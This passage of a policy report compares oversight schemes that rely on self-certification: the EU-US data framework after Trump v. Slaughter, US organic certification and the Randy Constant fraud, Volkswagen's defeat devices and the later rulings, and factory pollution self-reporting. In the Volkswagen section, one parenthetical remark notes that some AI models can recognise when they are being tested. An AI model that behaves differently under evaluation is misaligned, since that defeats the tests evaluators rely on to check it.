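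The argument about the FTC starts with the EU treaties, which require an independent authority to supervise data protection. A foreign country must offer essentially equivalent protection, and the Commission's decision relies on the FTC as the American equivalent of that authority. The decision refers to the FTC 259 times, by noyb's count. noyb concludes that if the American constitution now forbids an independent FTC, the conflict will continue under any president unless the EU changes its treaties or the United States changes or reinterprets its constitution.

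The weakest point is probably the second step, because equivalent protection does not have to be identical. Under the GDPR, the Commission must take into account whether a country has an independent supervisory authority, which is weaker than requiring one. Max Noll nevertheless argues in Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) that independence must be a precondition. He cites a 2010 case against Germany in which the Court of Justice required data protection authorities to be free of government influence even when they supervised only private companies.

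EU regulators have taken the problem seriously but have not reached noyb's conclusion. On 31 July 2026 the chair of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, wrote to the Commission. In her letter, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, Talus (2026) called independent supervision "one of the key elements" of an adequacy assessment and asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affected the framework. In paragraphs 58 to 60 of its decision, the Commission had written that a president can remove FTC commissioners only for cause, which is no longer true.

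noyb also says that the ruling undermines the review court. If Congress cannot create an independent executive body, it argues, a president cannot create one by order. This is less convincing. The Supreme Court was dealing with limits that Congress had placed on the president, whereas the review court's protection comes from limits that the executive placed on itself. Noll thinks such limits raise no comparable constitutional problem, and a contributor to IAPP's *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress* also disputes that the ruling reaches the review court. A president can still revoke the order, but that was already true when the Commission approved the framework.

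Noll suggests a similar fix, in which the president would restore the FTC's independence by executive order, at least for the part of the agency that handles European data. He doubts this will happen. The dismissed Democrats on the surveillance oversight board say Trump broke the order that was supposed to restrain him.

### The officials' reply

EU and US officials defended the framework at a privacy conference in November 2026. In *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, Duball (2026) reports that Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the Commerce Department, saw no "practical impact" from the ruling. He said the FTC could still enforce companies' public commitments, and that its existing orders and letters of commitment to the European Commission still stood. He added that a complaint reached the FTC only after the company, an independent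 complaints body and arbitration had all had a chance to resolve it.

This shows that the FTC still has its powers, but the European regulators had asked about its independence. An agency with full authority to sue a company may still hesitate if the president can dismiss its leaders for doing so. The long route to the FTC is not very reassuring either, because the private complaints bodies under Safe Harbor never referred a company to it.

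Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, said the matter was under "ongoing assessment". She stressed that the ruling chiefly concerned the commercial side of the framework rather than government access to data, and that it did not affect other means of transfer, such as standard contractual clauses. Her distinction has some merit, because both earlier annulments were based on government access. But it also means that a case about the FTC would test whether self-certified companies are supervised well enough, which the Court of Justice has not yet examined in detail. The court said in 2015 that self-certification depends on effective detection and supervision, but it struck down Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield without having to apply that test.

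### When the supervisor changes and the rules do not

The June 2026 ruling changed the position of the commissioners who would have to act against a company that stopped complying. The privacy principles, the companies' certifications and the Commission's decision stayed the same, so companies that had complied before the ruling were still complying after it. A scheme can fail in this way without any company breaking a promise.

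In March 2025, Biometric Update's *Trump’s firing of FTC members puts US-EU data transfers at risks* quoted a warning from Berin Szóka, president of the think tank TechFreedom. He pointed out that the FTC was supposed to supervise companies and the oversight board was supposed to supervise government agencies. Both had lost members within about two months, and he expected the end of their independence to doom the adequacy decision.

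So far the harm is only a risk. Neither noyb's letter nor the European regulators' letter identifies a case that the FTC dropped on political instructions. But such a case would be hard to spot, because the FTC brought few public cases on the substance of the privacy principles even when its commissioners were protected. The main safeguard in EU law is the Commission's duty to monitor changes and act on them, and in November the Commission was still assessing a ruling from June.

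### Where the cases stand

The framework remains in force, and companies are still joining. It had more than 2,800 members in October 2025, according to Allioui, and more than 3,700 in November 2026, according to the Commerce Department. On 19 November 2026 Duball reported that Latombe was still waiting for the Court of Justice to rule. Schrems had said in August that his lawyers were drafting a new challenge, but he had not yet filed it.

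The appeal may not produce a clear answer. The General Court never decided whether Latombe was entitled to bring the case, and Nash thinks the Court of Justice might find that he was not. Latombe also filed his grounds eight months before the Supreme Court's ruling, and his case concerns the law as it stood in 2023. Nash expects a later challenge to come through a national data protection authority, as Schrems's did, which would let the judges consider what has happened since. If Latombe loses, noyb's argument about the FTC will probably remain undecided until then.

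## Organic labels: from farmers' claims to paid certifiers

Organic labelling in the United States no longer relies on self-certification. Since October 2002, nearly every farm or food company that sells organic products has needed a certificate from an outside body accredited by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). Critics of Safe Harbor wanted more outside checks on companies, but the organic market shows that such checks can miss fraud. The largest organic fraud ever prosecuted in the country lasted at least seven years, and the man who ran it owned farms with genuine certificates.

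### From state rules to a national standard

Before 1990, the word "organic" had no single legal meaning in the United States. Private bodies and state agencies certified some farms, but no national rule required certification. According to *Implementing The Organic Foods Production Act*, standards could differ between states and even between certifiers in the same area. Food Quality & Safety reports that 18 states had their own programmes by 1990. In other states, shoppers might have only the farmer's claim to rely on.

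The industry asked for federal rules. Honest farmers had a commercial reason to want them, because organic food costs more to grow and buyers pay the higher price only if they believe the label. *Congress Mandates National Organic Food Standards* describes how Congress responded with the Organic Foods Production Act of 1990, when organic sales were a little over $1 billion a year.

USDA took seven years to propose regulations. The first draft would have allowed genetic engineering, sewage sludge and irradiation, and it drew nearly 275,000 public comments, most of them hostile. USDA dropped all three from the final rule, which it published in December 2000. The rule took effect on 21 October 2002.

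The act doesn't require farmers who sell no more than $5,000 of organic products a year to use a certifier. They must follow the same farming rules and can't use the USDA seal, but they may call their food organic, so their labels are still self-certified. The exemption fits the advice that self-certification is acceptable where a false claim would do little harm.

### Harvey v. Veneman

The first court challenge to the new rules was about what organic food may contain. Center for Food Safety's *Court Acts to Preserve Integrity of National Organic Program* identifies the claimant, Arthur Harvey, as an organic blueberry grower and organic inspector. He argued that USDA had written rules looser than the act allowed. On 26 January 2005 a federal appeals court, the First Circuit, partly agreed. Schwarzer (2005), the judge who wrote the opinion, ruled for Harvey on two of his seven counts and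 against him on five, but on one of those five the court still ordered a clarification that helped him. The Congressional Research Service therefore counts three holdings in his favour:

- Companies could not use synthetic substances in processing food labelled "organic".
- Farmers converting a dairy herd could not give it feed that was only 80 per cent organic for the first nine months of the one-year conversion.
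- A company could not use a non-organic ingredient simply because no organic version was on sale. USDA had to review each such ingredient individually.

The Congressional Research Service (2005) pointed out that the ruling affected USDA's regulations but not the act itself. In June 2005 the district court set a two-year timetable for carrying out the ruling. Congress amended the act before the end of that year, which the First Circuit later called "an obvious effort to save some of the challenged regulations". The amended act, as it appears in the U.S. Code (2015), lets processors use synthetic ingredients that are on an approved national list. It also lets a dairy farm feed a herd that is converting to organic from the farm's own land once that land is in its third year of organic management.

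Harvey challenged the scheme, but none of the three holdings concerned who inspects farms or who pays the inspector. He could win because Congress had put specific limits in the act, and the judges could check USDA's rules against them. His victory on synthetics did not last, because Congress could change those limits.

### How certification works and who pays for it

A farmer writes an organic plan, which a certifier must approve. The certifier then inspects the farm every year and checks records of what the farmer bought, grew and sold. USDA accredits and audits the certifiers. In its reply to a 2017 audit, USDA said its organic programme had 35 staff to oversee about 80 certifiers, which together certified more than 31,000 farms and businesses worldwide. That is nearly 900 operations per staff member, so USDA could not have inspected them all itself.

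The records matter because an inspector can learn little from the crop. A laboratory can tell whether corn is genetically modified, but no test shows that a farmer grew it organically. Tests for pesticide residues help only if the inspector takes a sample before the residues wash away.

Farmers choose their certifier and pay its fees. A certifier that turns down a large client loses the income, and the client can try another certifier. TRUSTe, the privacy-seal company, had the same conflict of interest. The act limits this conflict for organic certifiers by forbidding them to inspect a business in which they have a commercial interest or to accept anything from a client beyond the set fees, but the client still pays those fees. The conflict can affect results. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more accurately when the factories no longer chose and paid them.

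The evidence from organic farming is less direct. In 2010 USDA's inspector general, its internal auditor, reviewed four certifiers responsible for 5,000 operations and found that none tested crops for residues, although Congress had called for periodic tests 20 years earlier. Testing costs money and may upset clients, so certifiers competing on price would be likely to skip it. But USDA had never issued strict rules on testing, so even a certifier with no conflict of interest might have skipped it.

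### The Randy Constant fraud

Randy Constant farmed in Missouri and sold grain through Jericho Solutions, his brokerage in Ossian, Iowa. Between 2010 and 2017 he sold more than 11.5 million bushels of corn and soybeans, mostly as feed for chickens and cattle, and falsely labelled over 90 per cent of it as organic. He admitted to at least $142,433,475 in grain sales, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (2019). In 2016 his sales equalled about 7 per cent of the organic corn and 8 per cent of the organic soybeans grown in the United States. A Kansas City Star investigation, carried in the Associated Press' *Former Kan. ag businessman ran one of the biggest frauds in history* (2020), traced the scheme back to 2006 or 2007.

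Constant needed some real organic land to make the scheme work. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's charges against one of his suppliers, *United States of America vs. Tom Brennan* (2018), growing some crops on certified fields let him tell customers that all the grain came from there. In fact, he bought conventional grain from other farmers and mixed it with organic grain. He also sold crops from certified fields that had been sprayed with banned chemicals. A customer who asked for a certificate would have received a genuine one, because it covered the farm and not the particular load of grain.

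Some of the evidence given to third-party certifiers was also just a declaration. To certify new land, an applicant submits a signed history stating that nobody has used prohibited chemicals there for three years. On 30 May 2015 one of Constant's suppliers signed such a form for land he had never owned or farmed, and Constant signed it as the applicant, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Chillicothe Man Pleads Guilty to His Role in $142 Million Fraud Scheme*. An inspector visiting in 2015 would have had trouble finding out what someone had sprayed there in 2012.

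The yearly inspections did not expose Constant. One inspector, a friend of his who visited his fields for his certifier around 2007 or 2008, told the Star that everything had looked right and that she had not been lenient. Her account is believable, since he could have shown her false books and residue tests were not required.

USDA also missed a warning. In 2007 a soybean processor had a railcar of Constant's "organic" soybeans tested, and one sample was as much as 20 per cent genetically modified. The processor lost $100,000. According to the Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Company implicated in organic grain fraud connected to similar incident in 2007*, the processor's certifier, the Nevada Department of Agriculture, complained to USDA, but the processor never heard back. Jericho Solutions denied being at fault. The inspector general's 2010 audit found that USDA's organic programme rarely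 followed up complaints and sometimes took years to resolve them.

A competitor exposed Constant after noticing that he was selling too much grain at too low a price. Federal agents searched his house in June 2017. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud on 20 December 2018, and on 16 August 2019 a judge sentenced him to 122 months in prison. He had agreed to forfeit $128,190,128.

Constant did not have enough organic land to grow what he sold, and comparing his acreage with his sales would have shown this. Laura Batcha, the head of the Organic Trade Association, told FeedNavigator (*US organic fraud lawsuits call attention to ongoing regulatory change*, 2019) that USDA's database listed certified businesses but had no regional totals of organic acreage to compare with sales. Brokers could also trade organic grain without being certified. Each inspector looked at one business, and no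 one was responsible for adding up acreage and sales across the market.

The case therefore provides little evidence about the conflict of interest. Nobody has shown that Constant's certifier ignored the fraud to keep his fees, and a government inspector doing the same checks would probably have missed it too.

### The 2017 audit of imports

While Constant was selling his grain, the industry was mostly worried about imports. The head of the organic inspectors' association told the Star that "we were all looking at the Turkish grain fraud". A 2017 investigation found that three shipments of corn and soybeans, each weighing between 36 and 46 million pounds, had entered the country under false organic labels.

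The USDA Office of Inspector General's *National Organic Program International Trade Arrangements and Agreements*, published on 13 September 2017, helps explain how this could happen. The auditors visited seven US ports and concluded that USDA could not give reasonable assurance that anyone there checked whether organic shipments came from certified businesses. Customs officials told USDA that they had no authority to review organic import certificates. Trade statistics were also of limited use, because only 40 of more than 21,800 tariff codes were for organic products.

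USDA also had no system for making sure that owners stopped selling shipments as organic after fumigation. If inspectors found pests in an organic shipment, the owner could have it treated with the same chemicals as conventional produce, which meant that it was no longer organic.

USDA was also late in reviewing all three countries whose oversight of certifiers it had recognised, and one of the five trading partners whose organic standards it accepted as equivalent to its own. USDA agreed to all nine of the auditors' recommendations, but argued that inspections took place all along the supply chain and that no single checkpoint could replace them. The auditors looked for missing controls and did not estimate how much imported food was falsely labelled.

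### The 2023 enforcement rule

Congress ordered tighter controls in the 2018 farm bill, and USDA carried them out through the Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule. USDA published it on 19 January 2023 and required businesses to comply from 19 March 2024. The main changes, as set out in USDA's *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023), are these:

- Importers and many of the brokers and traders who previously needed no certificate must now have one.
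- Every organic shipment entering the country needs an import certificate.
- Certifiers must make unannounced inspections of at least 5 per cent of the businesses they certify each year.
- At every annual inspection the certifier must carry out a mass-balance audit, which compares the amount of organic product a business grew or bought with the amount it sold. The certifier must also trace products back to the previous certified business in the chain.
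- Certified businesses need a fraud-prevention plan, and inspectors must meet minimum standards of training and experience.

In a South Dakota case, USDA revoked the certificates of a business involved in a $71 million grain fraud. The people responsible carried on by setting up new brokerage firms, which did not need certificates.

USDA believes the new checks would have helped stop Constant earlier, which seems likely given how far his sales exceeded his harvest. A mass-balance audit still depends on the company's own records, but tracing the grain to its supplier makes those records harder to falsify because they have to match the supplier's. USDA expected the rule to cost businesses about $19 million a year and to bring benefits of about $33 million.

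It is still unclear how much fraud the rule has prevented since March 2024. A rise in inspections or certificates would show that certifiers were doing more work, but not how much conventional grain was still being sold as organic. Prosecutions take too long to tell us much. Constant pleaded guilty more than eight years after the start of the period covered by his case, so a fraud that began in 2024 might not reach a court until the 2030s. Before the rule, prison sentences had not deterred everyone. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cottonwood County Farmer Pleads Guilty in $19 Million Organic Grain Fraud Scheme* describes a certified farmer in Minnesota who resold conventional grain as organic from 2013 to 2021, continuing for more than a year after Constant was sentenced.

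The rule did not change who pays the certifiers.

### "Raised without antibiotics"

The label "raised without antibiotics" still depends largely on producers' documents. A meat company applies for approval of the label by sending supporting paperwork to the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of USDA that regulates meat. FSIS formally approves the label, but its officials judge papers that the producer has supplied, much as EPA did with Energy Star products before 2011.

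In 2024 USDA published the results of tests on liver and kidney samples from 196 cattle at 84 slaughterhouses in 34 states. It tested for more than 180 veterinary drugs and found antibiotic residues in about 20 per cent of the samples from the "raised without antibiotics" market. Researchers at George Washington University had already found cattle treated with antibiotics in this market, according to the university's *USDA Releases Updated Guidelines to Strengthen Meat and Poultry Guidelines* (2024).

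The sample was so small that, even if USDA had chosen the cattle at random, chance alone could move the result by five or six percentage points in either direction. The residues also don't show who gave the drugs, or whether the company selling the meat knew. An animal treated long before slaughter may test clean, so the real share of treated cattle could be higher.

USDA responded with new guidance on 28 August 2024. According to FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2024), the guidance recommends stronger documentation for claims about how animals were raised. For antibiotic claims, it also recommends either routine testing before slaughter or third-party certification that includes testing, as Food Safety Magazine reported, but it requires neither.

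The 20 per cent figure covers only one label, so it does not show that certified labels are more reliable. The closest figure for organic grain is Constant's share of the 2016 market, which is a minimum because it counts only the false sales of one seller whom the authorities happened to catch. Measuring how often a label is false requires testing products whether or not they are under suspicion. USDA could do that for antibiotics because the drugs leave traces in the animal.

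## Diesel cars: emissions tests run by the manufacturer

Before 2015, a carmaker could not sell a diesel model in the United States or the European Union until a government had approved its emissions. This was stricter than self-certification, but regulators based their approvals on laboratory tests that the manufacturer ran or paid for. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel vehicles with software that recognised those tests.

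### How a new model won approval

In the United States, the manufacturer tested prototypes in its own laboratory, following a government procedure, and sent the results to the EPA with an application for a certificate. The EPA repeated roughly 15 to 20 per cent of the tests. The manufacturer also had to disclose and justify any device that changed how the emission controls worked.

Under the European system, two outside bodies were involved in approving a car for sale, but the manufacturer could choose both. A testing service, often a private company, ran or witnessed the tests, and the manufacturer paid its fees. A national authority then granted an approval that was valid in every member state, so a carmaker could apply in any of them. National authorities probably felt some of the same pressure as organic certifiers, which risk losing clients if they are strict.

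*Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (2026), an English High Court judgment on claims by some 1.6 million diesel owners, describes the European emissions test. The car first stood for at least six hours at between 20 and 30 °C. A driver then drove it on rollers for just under 20 minutes, following a fixed pattern of speeds with four identical city phases and a faster one that briefly reached 120 km/h. The test measured several pollutants, including nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm human health and help form ozone and fine particles. The Euro 5 standard allowed a diesel car to emit an average of up to 180 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, and the later Euro 6 standard lowered the limit to 80.

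Those limits applied only in the laboratory. For ordinary driving, the law said more vaguely that manufacturers must ensure that emissions were "effectively limited".

Lawmakers knew that the test was unrealistic. A European Parliament committee observed in the 1990s that "Manufacturers will of course design their vehicles to meet the test cycle". In the 2007 regulation that set the Euro 5 and Euro 6 limits, lawmakers conceded that the test might need replacing so that results matched emissions on the road.

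### The ban on defeat devices

The main protection against manipulation was a ban on defeat devices. Roughly, a defeat device is any part of a car's design that uses readings such as temperature or speed to adjust the emission controls and makes them less effective in normal driving.

The EU took this definition almost word for word from American rules. The EPA had seen the need for a ban by 1972. Bernd Lange, the member of the European Parliament who proposed the EU version in 1997, later recalled that six truck manufacturers in the United States had used test-recognising software in the early 1990s. Regulators on both continents therefore knew about such software long before Volkswagen used it.

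EU law allows three exceptions. A device is lawful if the car needs it to protect the engine against damage or accident and to operate safely, if it works only while the engine starts, or if the official tests substantially cover the conditions in which it operates. In practice, the manufacturer was the first to decide whether an exception applied. It had to give the authority some information about how the emission controls behaved in the cold, but until May 2016 it did not have to describe every strategy that modified their normal operation.

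### Volkswagen's two modes

Diesel engines produce more NOx when fuel burns at high temperature with plenty of oxygen. Many cars therefore feed some exhaust gas back into the engine, which lowers both the temperature and the oxygen level. This exhaust gas recirculation also increases soot and fuel consumption, so carmakers have a commercial reason to reduce it whenever nobody is measuring NOx.

Volkswagen's software did so automatically. According to the EPA, it monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. If these matched a laboratory test, the emission controls worked fully, and otherwise the car switched to a mode that produced far more NOx. (Evaluators of AI models face a related problem, because some models can recognise a test.)

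The discovery came from outside the approval system. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment. The results, published in May 2014, compared each car's NOx with the US limit:

| Car | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 |
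| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below 1, except on a hilly rural route |

Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in a California government laboratory. More retesting of the usual kind would therefore have found nothing wrong.

The California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, and the EPA asked Volkswagen to explain. The company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and began a recall in December 2014. California tested repaired cars in 2015 and found that they still emitted too much on the road. The two regulators then made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to them that it had installed a defeat device, and on 18 September the EPA made the case public.

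Three cars are a tiny sample, but the excess emissions were too large to explain easily by chance or hard driving, and the BMW, also a diesel, emitted much less on the same roads. The threat to withhold approval also mattered, because Volkswagen had given unconvincing answers for more than a year and confessed when it stood to lose a year's sales.

### What the deception cost

The EPA's first notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to a US settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, or about $30,000 a car, mostly to buy back or repair cars and compensate their owners. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties.

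Fines and compensation total more than €32 billion, most of it in the United States, according to *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, a news report in Norway's Teknisk Ukeblad. Yet the cars in the EPA's notice were fewer than one in twenty of those with the software. Volkswagen's punishment was far heavier than that of a Safe Harbor company that made a false claim, which usually faced no fine for a first offence. But it came about eight years after the first cars with the software went on sale in the United States. The prospect of heavy penalties evidently did not deter the company, perhaps because it thought it was unlikely to be caught.

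European owners mostly had to go to court themselves. In April 2020, a judge in England ruled that Volkswagen had used a defeat device, which allowed 91,000 customers to continue their group claim (BNN Bloomberg, 2020). Volkswagen also offered European owners a software update, which took around 30 minutes at a garage, according to the judgment in that case, *Crossley & Ors v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft & Ors*. The update removed the test mode but led to a second dispute.

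### The engine-protection exception

Many manufacturers sold cars that had no software to recognise a test but reduced exhaust gas recirculation in cold or hot weather. They argued that recirculation at those temperatures left deposits that could damage parts, so the engine-protection exception applied. If "protection" included slowing ordinary wear, the exception could cover much of the time a car was driven.

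The Court of Justice of the European Union first ruled on defeat devices on 17 December 2020, in case C-693/18. Sidley's *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021), a law firm's summary, explains that a device which improves performance during approval tests is a defeat device even if the improvement sometimes occurs on the road too. The court held that preventing an engine from ageing or clogging up did not justify a device. Only an immediate risk of damage that made the car dangerous to drive could do so.

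On 14 July 2022, in *GSMB Invest*, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied this reasoning to Volkswagen's own repair. The case concerned a Volkswagen van that had received the update in 2017. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the van's emission controls now worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. The dealer disputed this, saying that recirculation continued in full down to an outside temperature of 10 °C and then fell gradually to zero at −5 °C. It also argued that every manufacturer of Euro 5 diesels used such a "temperature window" and that the German authority had accepted Volkswagen's.

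The Court of Justice took the facts as the Austrian court had given them and held that the window was a defeat device. "Normal" use meant real driving conditions in the EU, where temperatures below 15 °C are common. The judges then narrowed the exception in several ways:

- The manufacturer must show that the device both protects the engine and keeps the car safe to drive.
- The recirculation valve, its cooler and the particulate filter are not part of the engine, so protecting them is not enough in itself.
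- The need for a device exists only if no other technical solution could avoid the danger when the authority approved the car. High research or maintenance costs do not count.
- A device that operates for most of the year under normal conditions can never qualify.

The last point holds regardless of the engineering, because if a device could reduce emission controls for most of the year, the exception would apply more often than the ban.

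The German authority had approved Volkswagen's update, so owners and campaigners also needed a way to contest the regulator's decision. In November 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that recognised environmental groups could challenge an approval in court (*Approved environmental associations must be able to bring legal proceedings to challenge*, 2022). Deutsche Umwelthilfe, the German group behind the case, won in February 2023, when a court in Schleswig-Holstein found that the updated software was also a prohibited defeat device. In *CM and DS v Volkswagen AG* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a manufacturer could not avoid paying compensation by arguing that official approval had made its mistake about the law unavoidable.

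### The English group litigation

The English trial ran from October to December 2025, with closing arguments in March 2026. It tested the owners' claims on 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. The owners alleged about 40 defeat devices, around seven of which allegedly detected the emissions test.

Lady Justice Cockerill gave judgment on 10 July 2026, largely for the carmakers. According to the High Court's official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), she held that a device was unlawful only if it sensed the test or its boundaries and was meant to make the emission controls work better in the test than on the road, so a device that merely reduced their effectiveness outside the test was lawful.

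Only two devices met this definition. One altered engine cooling in a Mercedes and ran on a timer that, at test temperatures, lasted slightly longer than the test. Mercedes had removed it in December 2015, and the judge was not persuaded that it had affected NOx emissions in the sample car. The other was a method of injecting fuel in some Peugeot-Citroën cars. Its triggers coincided with the motorway part of the laboratory test, but in road tests it ran for only one second.

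The judge also considered what she would have decided under the owners' wider definition. The High Court's August 2026 ruling in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* sets out the results for four of the five manufacturers:

| Manufacturer | Devices alleged | Unlawful under the judge's definition | Unlawful under the wider definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 10 | 1 | 1 |
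| Peugeot-Citroën | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Renault | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Nissan | 8 | 0 | 4 |

By the owners' count, 12 of the 20 sample vehicles would have had unlawful devices under the wider definition. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm representing the owners, put the actual figure at three. For most of those 12 cars, the meaning of one sentence in the regulation therefore mattered more than the engineering evidence.

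Since Brexit, English judges may depart from new rulings of the Court of Justice, and Cockerill declined to follow *GSMB Invest*. She had heard weeks of expert evidence about many engines, while the European judges had considered one engine on limited facts. The parties before her agreed that the NOx limits did not apply outside the approval test, but the European judges seemed to assume that they did. She also thought the Austrian court had misled the European judges into believing that diesels had to pass a test at −7 °C.

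That last criticism is only partly fair. *GSMB Invest* quotes the sentence exempting diesels from the cold test and relies on a separate duty to show that an exhaust-cleaning device warms up quickly at −7 °C. But that duty has little to do with exhaust gas recirculation, so it only weakly supports the conclusion that the NOx limits applied in the cold.

Both definitions have drawbacks. Under the English one, a manufacturer may turn down its emission controls on an ordinary winter day, provided it does not design the change around the test. Cockerill objected that, on the owners' case, even a tiny, momentary reduction at −10 °C would be illegal, which might make every Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesel illegal. The European definition fits the aim of cleaner air better, but it leaves manufacturers less certain which adjustments are legal.

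The owners did win the right to sue a manufacturer directly for breaking the emissions rules. In *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026), the law firm Clifford Chance expects this to encourage claims over other regulatory standards. The August ruling let the damages trial go ahead against Mercedes alone. The company has argued that buyers suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*. On 8 October 2026 Cockerill refused the owners permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026), but they could still ask the Court of Appeal for it.

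### Three failures and their repairs

Car approval failed in three ways, and no single reform would have fixed them all. Volkswagen could write software to recognise the test because every laboratory ran the same one. The EU has since added a test on public roads, with portable equipment attached to the exhaust. It lasts 90 to 120 minutes and divides the distance roughly equally between city, rural and motorway driving, but has no fixed sequence of speeds. Authorities began monitoring the results in April 2016, and the test became compulsory for new models in September 2017. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, which the EU later cut to 1.43 times. The road test still covers only certain temperatures and speeds, so a manufacturer could in theory reduce the emission controls just outside those ranges.

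A less predictable test, such as a road test on a cold day, can reveal high emissions but cannot settle whether the law excuses them as necessary to protect the engine. To decide that, regulators needed to see the manufacturer's reasons and have a clear standard for judging them. In January 2017, the European Commission issued guidance telling authorities to demand proof of "catastrophic engine damage" and to reject arguments about long-term durability. By July 2017, manufacturers also had to declare that their cars contained no prohibited defeat device. This declaration makes it easier to hold a company to account for lying, but does little to resolve an honest disagreement over what "prohibited" means. The rules for the coming Euro 7 standard put more weight on results, and let a manufacturer leave a special emissions strategy out of its documents if the car stays within the limits while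 using it.

Regulators also seldom checked how approved cars performed on the road. California's investigation showed that a determined agency could do this, but it began only after outside researchers had published their figures. A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA warned manufacturers that it would add tests they could not predict. In the EU, rules in force since September 2020 require each country to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there in the previous year. The Commission can also test cars and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle. That is close to what the 2016 American settlement cost Volkswagen per car, though it may not deter manufacturers who expect few checks.

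Roadside and on-road measurements in Europe show that early Euro 6 diesels often emitted several times the laboratory limit for NOx, while models approved under the on-road limits emit far less. Some of the improvement comes from better exhaust treatment, but carmakers already had much of that technology before 2017, so the road test probably made them use it more fully. The effect of the market checks and the threat of fines is harder to isolate because they were introduced after the road test had changed the cars.

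## Factory pollution reports: declarations that courts hold against the company

Carmakers tested a few prototypes before a model went on sale, whereas American factories measure their own pollution for as long as they operate and report the results to the government. Environmental groups have used those reports to sue the companies. Companies have fought such lawsuits for decades, but self-reporting has survived.

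The system is only partly self-certification, because a factory first needs a government permit that sets its pollution limits. Once it has the permit, its statement that it kept within those limits stands unless someone disputes it.

### Who measures and who signs

The Clean Water Act lets a factory discharge pollutants into American waters only under a permit. EPA or a state agency sets the limits and specifies where, how often and by what method the factory must take samples. The factory sends the results to the agency in a discharge monitoring report. Under the act, officials may enter the site, copy records and take their own samples.

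Regulators only occasionally collect pollution data themselves. EPA's *Monitoring and Reporting Requirements in NPDES Permits* (2021), a training course for officials who write permits, explains that a regulator with an unlimited budget might collect all the data itself or have an impartial third party do it. No regulator has that budget, so officials generally rely on the factory's own data.

A senior executive, the plant manager or someone they have authorised in writing must sign each report. eCFR's *Signatories to permit applications and reports*, a federal regulation, requires signers to certify "under penalty of law" that the information is true, accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge, after asking the people who gathered it. A knowingly false statement can bring two years in prison and a $10,000 fine for a first offence. Knowingly breaking a permit limit carries a higher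 maximum of three years and $50,000 a day, so the extra penalty for lying may do little to deter a manager who is already breaking the limit.

Operators of large sources of air pollution have similar duties under the Clean Air Act. According to eCFR's *Permit content*, they must file monitoring reports at least every six months and a compliance certification at least once a year. In the certification, a responsible official states, for each permit term, how compliance was checked and whether it was continuous or intermittent, and lists every deviation. EPA's *Criminal Provisions of the Clean Air Act* gives a maximum of two years in prison for making a false statement or tampering with a monitor, doubled for a second conviction.

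A Safe Harbor company declared only that it complied, but a factory must also report its violations. Environmental groups look for these admissions.

### Sierra Club v. Union Oil

Union Oil's refinery discharged treated wastewater into San Pablo Bay, California. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, counted 76 permit breaches in the refinery's reports for 1979 to 1983 and sued in 1984. The Clean Water Act lets private citizens bring such cases, known as citizen suits, and ask for both penalties and an order to stop the breaches.

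After a five-day trial, the district court excused the company on all 76 counts. It attributed 50 breaches to unusually heavy rain and a few others to rare human error. It found that another 13 were not breaches, either because the discharge was within the limit or because the figure came from a mistake in sampling or analysis.

In *Sierra Club v. Union Oil Company of California* (1987), the Ninth Circuit reversed this result for 74 of the 76 and sent the other two back for the trial judge to decide whether they had happened. The appeals court rejected the rain defence because Union Oil's permit did not include one and the company had not followed the proper procedure to add it. The judges also considered the refinery inadequate, because its storm basins could generally hold only the kind of storm expected once in ten years and it had exceeded even the higher limits that the permit allowed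 in wet weather. They refused to excuse occasional mistakes on the ground that most of the refinery's readings were good.

Union Oil said that seven of its reports were wrong because of sampling errors. The court held that a company "may not impeach its own reports by showing sampling error". Congress had wanted enforcement to depend on narrow facts, without long investigations. Citizen groups could see only the published reports, so suing would be a considerable risk if the company could later produce private evidence that the figures were meaningless. The judges worried most that the excuse would reward companies for "sloppy laboratory practices".

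The rule can be harsh, since a company may pay a penalty for pollution that never happened. But the company is in charge of the sampling and can prevent sampling mistakes more easily than anyone else. The rule also works only against the company. A clean report does not protect it, and the same judgment let the Sierra Club add claims about breaches that Union Oil had allegedly left out of its reports.

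Another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, was less strict. In 2004 it allowed laboratory error as a defence, after the steelmaker Allegheny Ludlum argued that its laboratory had overstated the zinc in its discharges.

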